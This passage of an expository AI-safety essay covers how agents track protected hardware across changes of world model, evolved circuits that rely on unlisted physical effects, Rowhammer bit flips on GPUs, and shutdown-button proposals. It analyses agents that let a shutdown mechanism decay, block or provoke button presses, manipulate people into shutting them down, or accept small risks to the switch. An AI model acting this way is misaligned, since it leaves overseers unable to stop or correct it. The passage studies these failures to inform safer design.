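- Write a program that searches each new model for something with the right structure, such as objects that bond to four others of the same kind.
- Identify a category by its effects, for example by treating diamond as the cause of a set of labelled pictures.
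- Have the agent ask its programmers about ambiguous cases.

Applied to memory unit 3, the second and third methods still leave the original choice between the migrated contents and the board. A search for "whatever returns these records" finds the contents, while a search for "whatever lights this lamp" finds the board. The agent could resolve the ambiguity by asking the programmers, but it would first have to identify them, and a change of model could disrupt its definition of "programmers" too. The article also suggests treating the boundaries of a category as a historical fact that the agent cannot influence. Otherwise the agent might have a reason to change the world so that something convenient, such as a dummy board, fitted the definition.

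Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that we cannot even measure how well an agent achieves its goals without solving this problem. A complete history of a simulated environment is a computer program together with a record of inputs and outputs, whereas people state their goals in terms of things like money or flourishing humans. To score the history, we would have to find in it the "flawed and leaky abstractions" that our goals refer to. Soares considers de Blanc's work a preliminary step and the problem still open. Soares and Fallenstein also ask which kinds of world model allow such a search. Their question suggests that designers might choose a model partly because it is easy to inspect.

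Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, doubts that ontology identification is a single problem and treats it as a group of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. One large category is changes in granularity, which include straightforward reductions and cases of multiple realizability, where different physical systems can do the same job. Describing one board in terms of its cells would be a fairly simple reduction. Memory that moves between machines is a case of multiple realizability.

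More examples would help only if they included the right cases. The post *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where a system would get information about our values if it had learned only from a limited set of answers to factual questions. Migration raises the same question, because a million examples of intact and broken boards would not show whether a migrated unit had survived. The designers have to supply that information in a new example, an instruction, or a built-in preference for some translations.

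A commenter on the Arbital article thought the problem was partly an artefact of the diamond example, which encourages designers to specify a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. He considered that approach a dead end. He thought an agent that learned what "programmer" means from its perceptions could use the same method to update the meaning when it learned new physics. He still saw a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but found this a strange way to approach it. His objection supports the case against fixed definitions, since a fixed definition of "memory unit 3" relies on the approach he dismisses. It also suggests that a learned concept might survive where a written definition would not.

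### Concepts that carry over between models

The strongest reply to the argument from reinterpretation is that good concepts carry over. Physicists still talk about temperature, although they now explain it by the motion of molecules. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognize, and researchers have had some success in merging separate networks. This suggests that different minds often form similar concepts.

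Wentworth and Lorell prove when such a match is guaranteed. In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, something the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. The theorem assumes two conditions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ together.
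- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of the latent variable is known. The latent variable therefore explains everything that connects them.

Under these conditions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies a third condition:

- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the value of Alice's latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

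A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is roughly a natural latent, because we can work out the temperature from any sizeable region of the gas, and the detailed states of two separate regions are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

The proof starts with the case where X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, which makes it information that the two parts share. Bob's variable explains everything they share, so it must contain this information. Conversely, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if each part reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

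The result also holds approximately, in that a small failure of redundancy leads to only a small failure of translation. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The batches nearly always have the same median, so each almost determines the median of the other. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.058 bits, and the theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

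This seriously challenges the fourth step of the argument. If a definition refers to a natural latent, any new model that meets the conditions must contain the same information, even if its objects look completely different. However, the theorem does not provide the translation, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Whether "my own hardware" is a natural latent

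The first condition fails for memory unit 3. Let X₁ be the lamp and X₂ the query. In the old model, "unit 3 is intact" explains why they nearly always agree. In the new model they can disagree, because migration turns off the lamp without stopping the answers. The two models therefore give different probabilities for the same pair of observations, so the theorem does not apply. The designers could look for another pair on which the models agree, but they need the translation most when the new model predicts something that the old one ruled out.

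Redundancy depends on how the system stores its data. Suppose a record consists of eight random bits, and let X₁ and X₂ be the contents of two machines. If each machine holds a complete copy, either one reveals the whole record. The copies are independent once we know the record, apart from unrelated faults, so the record is a natural latent. If the software instead splits the record, with four bits on each machine, each machine leaves the other four bits unknown. The approximate theorem then allows an error of up to 2 × 4 = 8 bits, which is the entire record. Bob could model both machines perfectly without any concept of the record, because the two halves share no information.

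Observing the same hardware at two different times would give no reason to prefer the translation by contents. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which part of the state stays the same over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The unchanged part should then be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. A stored record stays the same from one day to the next, but so do the locations of the machines and most of their worn-out cells. Someone who knew only the record could still use yesterday's worn-out cells to predict today's, so the record does not satisfy mediation. A variable containing everything that persists might satisfy it, but that variable would combine the record with its location and the condition of its chips.

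"My own hardware" is harder still, because the phrase covers the material, the program running on it and its role in producing the agent's decisions. A planner that runs on one processor may leave no complete record of its state anywhere else. The phrase probably does not name a single natural latent, although some of the things it covers may be.

Designers could use this by keeping complete copies of critical code on independent machines and defining the protected component as the information the copies share. That definition would be more likely to survive a change of model than one that named a circuit board. But it would protect only the information, so an agent could keep every copy of the off-switch code intact and still cut the wire that connects the switch to the machines.

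## Evolved circuits, memory faults and physical effects missing from a definition

A definition can name the right component and still describe it incompletely. Engineers describe a chip as cells, wires and stored bits, but the physical chip also has heat, leaking charge and stray electrical coupling between neighbouring parts. The Gödel machine in the overheating example lost its off-switch code because its hardware axioms left out one such effect, which the machine came across by accident. A search that tests its candidates on real hardware can go further and select designs that depend on effects nobody listed, because it keeps whatever works.

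### A tone detector without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit that artificial evolution designed directly on a reconfigurable chip. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, presented the work at a conference in 1996. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections an engineer can change by rewriting bits in the chip's memory. Thompson's chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells. He used a 10 × 10 corner, which needs 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell.

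The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson supplied neither a clock nor a timing capacitor, either of which would have made this easy. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, so the circuit had to get slow timing out of very fast parts, which many people thought was impossible.

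The search repeated a short cycle, starting from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits:

1. A computer loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
2. It scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It produced the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, with a preference for those that had scored well. Each new string had 2.7 mutations on average.

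At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations needed just over two weeks. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best one appeared to work, apart from rare spikes that disappeared at around generation 4,100.

The score depended only on the output voltage, so the search did not have to use the cells as logic gates. The strange waveforms that Thompson saw during the search suggest that it often used the cells as analogue amplifiers instead.

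### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells the circuit needed. He traced every route through the wires and cells that could carry a signal to the output, and about half of the circuit had no such route. Next, a program picked cells at random and held each one's output at a constant 0 or 1. If performance fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the cell fixed and went on to another. Thompson reports that the working circuit has 32 cells.

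This test also picked out several cells, shaded grey in his diagram, that had no route to the output but still affected it. Holding constant one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as an unwanted pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. Holding constant the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell's function output went nowhere. Two active signals did pass through that cell on separate connections. Thompson describes a severe effect for only this cell, though retellings sometimes claim that the circuit stops working if any one of its unconnected cells is disabled.

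He suggested that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The grey cells all lie on or beside the path of timing-critical signals, so they probably work by slightly changing delays. The main timing mechanism is still unexplained. The same logic diagram fails both in simulation and when built from separate chips with similar delays.

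### What a list of parts leaves out

Designers who wanted to protect the tone detector might list every cell with a route to the output and let the system reuse the rest. The list would match the wiring diagram but omit the grey cells. As with the server-room rule, the designers might not notice the gap until a stronger system loaded new functions into those cells and disabled the detector.

Thompson's clamping test would produce a better list, but it exposed a problem with the definition of damage. Fixing certain cells in the top-left corner reduced the score by too little for the program to notice, but fixing all of them caused an obvious loss. Thompson had to intervene and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change. Small losses like these could defeat a rule. Suppose ten cells each contribute 0.3% of a circuit's performance, and a test can detect a loss of 1%. If the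 test compares the circuit with its state just before each change, all ten changes pass and the circuit loses 3%. If it compares the circuit with the original, the fourth change fails.

The designers could protect the function instead, with a rule such as "the chip must still distinguish the two tones". This covers every cell that matters, even if nobody knows why it matters. But then they have to specify the conditions under which the function must hold. The circuit evolved at about 31°C, give or take 5°C, and worked perfectly over that range. At 43°C its output for the fast tone occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C its output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

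The circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Moving the records from memory unit 3 preserved their contents and left only the board behind. This circuit performed worse after the move even though all 1,800 bits were unchanged, so under a definition based on stored contents, a damaged circuit would have counted as intact.

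Human designers seldom have this trouble, according to Thompson, because they break a system into parts, restrict how the parts can interact, and repeat this at each level until they understand the whole. A list of parts is therefore accurate for a conventional chip as long as those restrictions hold, but Thompson's experiment deliberately removed them.

### The evolved radio

Some evolved circuits depend on things outside the hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors. Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably because they picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The scoring rule allowed this because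 it rewarded a strong output signal even if it was noise.

Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them or a soldering iron on a nearby bench. An inventory of the board would not include the soldering iron. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the experimenter has to decide in advance which influences to simulate. Someone writing a fixed definition also has to decide in advance which influences to include.

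### A possible world that breaks the evaluator

Thompson's computer scored the circuits from outside, so faults in the circuits could not change the scoring program. On LessWrong, the commenter chantiel described an agent whose evaluator is itself faulty. The agent's designers have a mathematical specification of utility and a program that implements it on real hardware. The program returns the specified value for almost every possible world, but processing the description of one world, W, disturbs the hardware so that the program returns 999,999,999.

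The planner goes through the available plans one at a time. It predicts the world that would follow from each plan, asks the program for that world's utility, and keeps the plan if the answer beats the best so far. With four plans and invented values between 0 and 1, the loop runs like this:

| Step | Resulting world | Specified utility | Value returned | Best after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
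| 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | A |
| 2 | B | 0.7 | 0.7 | B |
| 3 | W | 0.1 | 999,999,999 | W |
| 4 | D | 0.9 | 0.9 | W |

The agent then carries out the plan that leads to W, the worst of the four according to the specification. Changing the order would make no difference, because W wins every comparison.

A critic in the discussion first took this for wireheading. Chantiel replied that the agent tampers with nothing and runs the loop as written. The fault happens while the agent is scoring a plan, without the agent trying to cause it.

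### Whether the agent would repair the fault

The critic's main objection was that chantiel had shown what a fault could do, but not that the agent would want the fault. The critic compared a world X, where the agent keeps the faulty evaluator, with a world Y, where it has a sound one. The faulty program errs only on W, so it should score X and Y as the specification does, and the specification would presumably favour Y. Chantiel first answered that the agent would prefer X because X leads to W, but then accepted that an agent that had not yet found W would have a reason to repair its evaluator.

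The theorem that realistic agents preserve their goals does not settle this, because the agent's goal could be either the specification, which a repair preserves, or whatever the physical program returns, which a repair changes.

The critic's comparison also depends on how much detail the agent considers. If keeping the faulty evaluator would lead the agent to bring about W, then a full description of how X turns out includes a description of W, and scoring that description could trigger the fault. The agent gets a sound answer only if it considers X in general terms, as a world in which a hardware error determines its plans. Chantiel allowed that the agent might reason this abstractly but pointed out that nothing in the loop guarantees that it does so first.

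The critic thought the agent would have plenty of time to formally verify its code, add checks for corrupted data, and run several differently compiled copies of the evaluator, so that one input would be unlikely to disturb them all in the same way. If three copies returned 0.1, 0.1 and 999,999,999 for W, taking the middle value would give 0.1, while taking the average would give about 333 million and W would still win. But formal verification can miss a hardware fault for the same reason the Gödel machine's proof can, and the code that compares the copies also runs on hardware that can fail.

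Chantiel answered that the outcome depends on whether the search reaches W before the agent makes the repair. Suppose one plan in a million leads to W, and the planner examines plans in random order. If the repair comes after 10,000 plans, the chance that the search finds W first is 1%. If a faster search examines 500,000 plans in the same time, the chance is 50%. If the agent also becomes fifty times faster at making repairs, the chance returns to 1%. Chantiel suspected that an AI might be much better at narrow technical problems, such as finding an input that makes a function return a huge number, than at noticing that its hardware needed attention. The critic expected natural faults to crash the system or break something unimportant. Neither offered evidence about how fast the search would be relative to the repair.

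Practical searches seldom go in random order, and Thompson's work suggests why this matters. His earlier experiments checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed. Evolution succeeded once the score rewarded very small improvements. If a fault raises the score for W alone, worlds that resemble W score no higher than before, so a gradual search would have nothing to guide it toward W. The agent could still reach W by luck, or by using a detailed model of its own hardware to work out which inputs would disturb that hardware. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed the second way, though the same model would also help it find and repair the fault.

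### Bits that change without an instruction

Memory faults of the kind chantiel had in mind do occur. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Accessing one row very frequently can drain charge from cells in the next row until a bit there flips. This is called a disturbance error, and deliberately exploiting it is known as Rowhammer. The bit changes even though no instruction wrote to it, which violates the storage axiom in the Gödel machine example.

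*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4. A rule that allowed unlimited reads, on the assumption that reading leaves memory unchanged, would therefore have become less safe even if neither its wording nor the system following it had changed.

Lin and colleagues produced the first such errors in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They found eight flipped bits in the parts of an NVIDIA A6000 that they tested. They then altered the weights of five image-recognition networks belonging to another user of the same card. They report that one flip was enough to reduce each network's accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

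One bit can do this much because a floating-point number has an exponent that sets its scale. In the 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's leading bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 would become 32,768, which is large enough to dominate the calculations that use it. In the common 32-bit format, the same error would turn a stored utility of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, far more than Chantiel's figure of 999,999,999.

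The experiment had limits. Lin and colleagues had turned error correction off, and they found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory. NVIDIA said in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that the risk varies with the memory device, platform and system settings.

### Errors that the correction misses

NVIDIA advised its customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. According to Lin and colleagues, this can slow neural networks on an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the card's memory. In the usual code, any two valid patterns differ by at least four bits. After one flip, the original is still the nearest valid pattern, so the memory restores it. After two flips, the data may be equally close to two valid patterns, so the memory can report an error but not repair it. Three flips can leave the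 data one bit away from a different valid pattern, and the memory then changes the data to that wrong pattern.

In 2026 researchers showed that all this can happen on real cards. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that researchers at the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech concluded that error correction could slow such attacks but not stop them entirely. The Toronto group behind the 2025 experiment followed up with *GPUThor* (2026). According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), this attack defeated error correction on four NVIDIA workstation cards and gave an ordinary program control of the host computer. The group recorded 387 double errors, which the cards detected but could not repair, and two triple errors, which the cards silently changed to the wrong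 value.

Error correction is itself a fixed definition of damage, which its designers wrote for the faults they expected. Two silent errors are very few, but they matter for any safeguard that relies on the correction system's report. Under a rule such as "the off-switch code must show no uncorrected errors", a wrongly repaired instruction would count as intact. Separately comparing the code with a backup copy could catch the error, if both the backup and the comparison were sound.

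The remaining defences reduce the risk without removing its cause. OSG (2026), a security notice for a network of research computers, warned that a driver update alone would not fully solve a hardware problem. It told administrators to keep error correction on and to restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. The Next Web reports that the researchers also advise against sharing a card between users who do not trust each other, and recommend treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as a sign of attack. A full solution would need new memory that tracks how heavily each row is used and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip, or that corrects several flips at once. When Sims's article was published, nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research.

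### From small searches to more capable systems

Thompson's search used no knowledge of electronics and ran only about 250,000 tests, yet it produced a circuit that depended on effects Thompson had not described and could not fully explain. So even a search without intelligence or motive can make a list of parts incomplete. A more capable system that tested changes on its own hardware could plausibly do the same on a larger scale, because it could try more designs and keep those that worked.

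The case is weaker for a system that plans inside a model. Layzell simulated his evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits, but they did not oscillate in simulation. A planner with such a model could not discover what the real transistors do, however long it searched. It might cause harm through an effect missing from its model, but it could not plan to use that effect. To do that, it would need experiments, a better model, or information from people who had already studied the hardware.

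The memory experiments show that conventional hardware also has unlisted effects, and that one changed bit can ruin a program. But people found those faults by deliberately looking for them, with considerable effort. None of the experiments involved an evaluator that failed while scoring a description of a possible world. They make chantiel's fault physically credible but don't show that a planner would ever encounter it.

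Thompson's experiment also included a protection that held. All the connections in the chip carry signals in only one direction, so no setting of the cells can join two outputs together, and according to Thompson no setting can damage the device. He could therefore let the search write any of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible settings without checking them first. For the same reason, a stronger search over those settings would have been no more dangerous to the chip. The tone detector did not have this protection, and a single changed bit in the wrong cell could ruin it.

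## The shutdown button as a protected part

Most protected components help a system do its work, so it has a reason to look after them even if nobody tells it to. It has no such reason to look after a shutdown button. A factory agent makes just as many items when its button is broken, and more if somebody would otherwise have pressed the button. People still need the button, so designers have to give the agent a reason to keep it working.

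### Requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. A corrigible system would let people alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive them. It would also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. To make the subject manageable, they studied a smaller question, now called the shutdown problem: what utility function should an agent with a shutdown button have? They set five requirements:

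1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes its normal utility function.

In the model, the agent takes an action, observes whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The programmers supply a normal utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown function U_S, which rewards stopping safely.

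The obvious way to combine the two, applying U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose carrying on is worth 10. If shutting down is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 100, it gains by getting them to press it, and it might deliberately do harm to make them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later showed that the problem is general. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, his three theorems show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions often try to prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it, even when they must give something up to do so.

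### The correction term

A possible solution is to make the agent indifferent to the button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, but an indifferent one would have no reason to.

Soares and colleagues achieve indifference by adding a correction term f to the shutdown function:

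U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The first part of f compensates the agent for the normal utility it loses by shutting down. The second part cancels whatever the agent expects to gain from U_S. After someone presses the button, f does not affect the agent's behavior, because the first action is in the past and f is a constant. The agent therefore maximizes U_S by shutting down.

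Before that point, f makes the expected utility of each action the same in both cases:

E[U | pressed, a] = E[U_S | pressed, a] + f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a].

The agent therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button. It will not give up anything, however little, to change the probability of a press.

### Why an indifferent agent lets the button decay

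Under the same equation, the agent has no reason to maintain the button. Suppose a factory agent can get a utility of 10 from its task whether or not the button works, and maintaining the shutdown mechanism reduces that utility by 1. If someone presses the button, U_S is 100 if the machines stop safely and 0 if they keep running.

| First action | Normal utility if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Correction f | Corrected utility if somebody presses |
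|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the mechanism | 9 | 100 | −91 | 9 |
| Let it decay | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agent lets the mechanism decay, because 10 is more than 9 in either case. Raising the reward for a safe stop from 100 to a million would only change f in the first row from −91 to −999,991. Without the correction term, and with a 20% chance of a press, maintenance would be worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 100 = 27.2 and neglect only 8, but the agent would also want someone to press the button. The correction removes both the incentive to maintain the mechanism and the incentive to get the button pressed.

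Soares and colleagues prove that if one of two actions has even slightly higher normal utility, the agent prefers it, however badly it does under U_S. In their example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site would not spend even a moment making the machinery obey the shutdown button. The agent therefore fails the fourth requirement. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists, among the aims of this research, an AI that wants to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. The correction term does not achieve that.

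Indifference can also give the agent a perverse reason to keep the button. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the agent would value its plan at 10. If the plan required a working button, the agent would spend resources on maintaining the button, but only to shut itself down after bad luck.

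Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might remove this second fault. They expect the neglect to be harder to fix, because compensating the agent for lost utility is central to the method. Another version of Armstrong's technique avoids the neglect but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also reject explicit penalties for blocking the button, partly because of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. They consider it a mistake to build a system that searches for a way around a penalty, even if it never finds one.

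### Other reasons to keep a button

An agent that is unsure what people want may value the button as a source of information. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a human's decision to switch the agent off is evidence that continuing would have been bad by the agent's own standards.

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. People will press a working shutdown button only in the bad case, which makes the outcome worth 0, and maintaining the button reduces the plan's value by 1. The agent expects 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 if it maintains the button and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to maintain it. Now suppose the agent learns more and lowers the chance of a bad outcome to 2%. It then expects 8.8 with maintenance and 9.4 without. The agent's improved model, which may still be mistaken,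 has removed its reason to maintain the button.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out a related limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted themselves. If the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the result applies only to an agent already trying to maximize a human's utility, which is hard to achieve.

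In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose a very different agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would shut down instead of harming people, much like the tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggested for AIXI. It would have a reason to preserve its means of shutting down, but also a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider the objection about manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

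*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) reports a more favourable result for a safety layer added to a utility-maximizing agent. In Holtman's model, the agent gains an incentive to protect key elements of the layer, and he proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer. This restriction resembles Goertzel's assumption that nobody interferes with the hardware.

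*ShutdownMod* (2026) lists several newer approaches, including time-limited goals and "POST-style" preferences. An agent with POST-style preferences compares only futures of the same length, so it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. This may remove the incentive to resist shutdown, but it does not obviously give the agent a reason to use any of its resources to protect the button.

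### Nayebi's ranked terms

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives access to the switch its own term and ranks it above the task. He uses a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant and the human may each see only part of the situation. The assistant can disable the switch and act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. It can also send the human a message. Five terms determine its score:

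| Term, from highest rank to lowest | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 11 |
| Switch access | 0 if the chance that the switch works is unaffected, otherwise minus the size of the change | 10 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Caution | Minus the average effect on a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply survives | 3 |
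| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

The assistant maximizes the weighted sum of these scores. Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if the earlier ones are the same. A weighted sum behaves like this if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Besides decreasing order, he requires

w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅
w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅
w₄ > (2B/c)w₅,

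where c is the size of the smallest non-zero penalty that the caution term can give. The weights in the table satisfy all three conditions if B and c are both 1.

His first theorem covers a single round. An assistant that switches from acting at once to waiting gains 2 × 11 = 22 points for deference. It can lose at most 8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task, so the best policy is always to wait. Replacing a lie with a true statement gains 8 and loses at most 5, so the best policy is also truthful. By the same reasoning, caution takes priority over the task, so the assistant does as well on the task as it can without giving up deference, truthfulness or caution.

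The theorem holds whatever the human knows and however the human responds. This is an advantage over the off-switch game, in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes. The theorem does not guarantee a good outcome. If acting is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, a perfectly obedient assistant still produces −2 when the human approves everything. To prove that people benefit overall, Nayebi must assume that they switch the assistant off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

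Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements if the agent can replace its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. He says the gaps between the weights avoid this result. But a weighted sum is still a single number, so an agent maximizing it would make the same replacement if it could. This problem doesn't affect the single-round theorem, because the agent can't replace its rewards in that game.

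### Upkeep under the switch-access term

The switch-access term protects the switch from the assistant, but not from ordinary wear. In the revised version of February 2026, Nayebi compares each action with doing nothing at that step, as Krakovna and colleagues did. The term penalizes the assistant for any change in the chance that the switch works, even an improvement.

Take the factory example again, with every value divided by ten so that the task is worth 1 and upkeep costs 0.1. Suppose that without upkeep the switch has a 20% chance of failing in the next round. Using the weights in the table, and leaving out the terms that are the same for both proposals,

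upkeep: 0.9 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.1
neglect: 1 − 0 = 1.

The term designed to protect the switch therefore gives the assistant a stronger reason to neglect it. The 2025 version compares the action with the present state, so it would count a loss caused by neglect. But it would also penalize the assistant for repairing a broken switch.

A one-sided penalty that ignored improvements would not apply to upkeep, but upkeep would still reduce the assistant's reward by 0.1, so the assistant would still neglect the switch. A reward for keeping the switch as reliable as it was at the start would make upkeep worthwhile. But it would also give the assistant a reason to obstruct designers who wanted to remove the switch or replace it with a less reliable one, much like the agent in the conveyor-belt restaurant. Unless designers define maintenance carefully, it may be safer for people to maintain the switch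 themselves, or to make upkeep part of the task and remove the penalty for it.

### A 5% risk of losing the switch

Nayebi criticizes finite penalties because an unlimited task reward can outweigh them. He therefore limits the task reward, but a limited reward can still outweigh a small chance of a large penalty.

Suppose the assistant can propose either of two actions. The safe one earns 0. The risky one earns 1, the most the task can yield, but has a 5% chance of disabling the switch. The penalty for losing the switch is 10, so the expected penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The risky action is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0 for the safe one, and the assistant prefers it. Both proposals involve waiting for approval, so the deference term does not favor either one.

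The three weight conditions allow this choice, since the weights 11, 10, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy them. Nayebi's single-round theorem excludes it by assuming that an assistant that waits never disables the switch. According to the proof, the switch needs no further condition on the weights. But an approved action can still have side effects, and the human may not know about the 5% risk.

The caution term can add protection if its list of measures includes the switch, an inclusion Nayebi makes optional. With two measures on the list, a 5% risk to the switch produces an average effect of 0.025. If this is the smallest penalty that can occur, c is 0.025 and the third condition requires w₄ to exceed 80. The switch-access weight must be higher still, so the risk lowers the score by more than 4 points through that term alone, and the assistant refuses.

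But these weights would be too small to stop the assistant from taking a smaller risk that the designers had overlooked. With weights of 83 for switch access and 81 for caution, a 0.5% risk carries a penalty of about 0.6, so the assistant accepts it for a gain of 1. If it accepts 100 independent risks of this size, its chance of losing the switch is about 39%.

In the revised paper, Nayebi suggests rounding every non-zero caution penalty up to a multiple of some minimum. If the minimum is 0.1 and w₄ is 21, even a one-in-a-billion risk lowers the total score by 2.1, more than the whole range of the task score. The assistant therefore refuses any risk as long as a perfectly safe proposal exists. But when every proposal carries some risk, rounding gives a 2% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk the same caution penalty. The switch-access term still distinguishes them, but with a weight of 22 it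 subtracts only 0.44 for the larger risk, so a task gain of 1 can outweigh it. Nayebi also suggests ignoring caution penalties below a threshold, which would reduce the total penalty for small risks.

Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue for a stricter ranking in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). "Non-Archimedean" means that no quantity of the lesser good adds up to any amount of the greater one. *The Law of Stop* quotes their view that the utility gap "should be infinitely larger" than the values of tasks. An agent with such a gap would refuse the 5% risk however valuable the task was.

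It would also put any reduction in risk ahead of the task. If checking the switch again lowered the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in two billion, the agent would check again instead of doing its task. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use valuable resources to verify it repeatedly. Designers may therefore have to choose an acceptable level of risk, because a definition that only requires the agent to preserve the switch does not include one.

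### Guarantees over many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the results to several rounds and allows for small errors in the learned terms and in the assistant's planning. It puts an upper bound on the chance that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or incurs a caution penalty. It gives no separate bound for losing the switch, because the proof again assumes that this cannot happen while the assistant waits.

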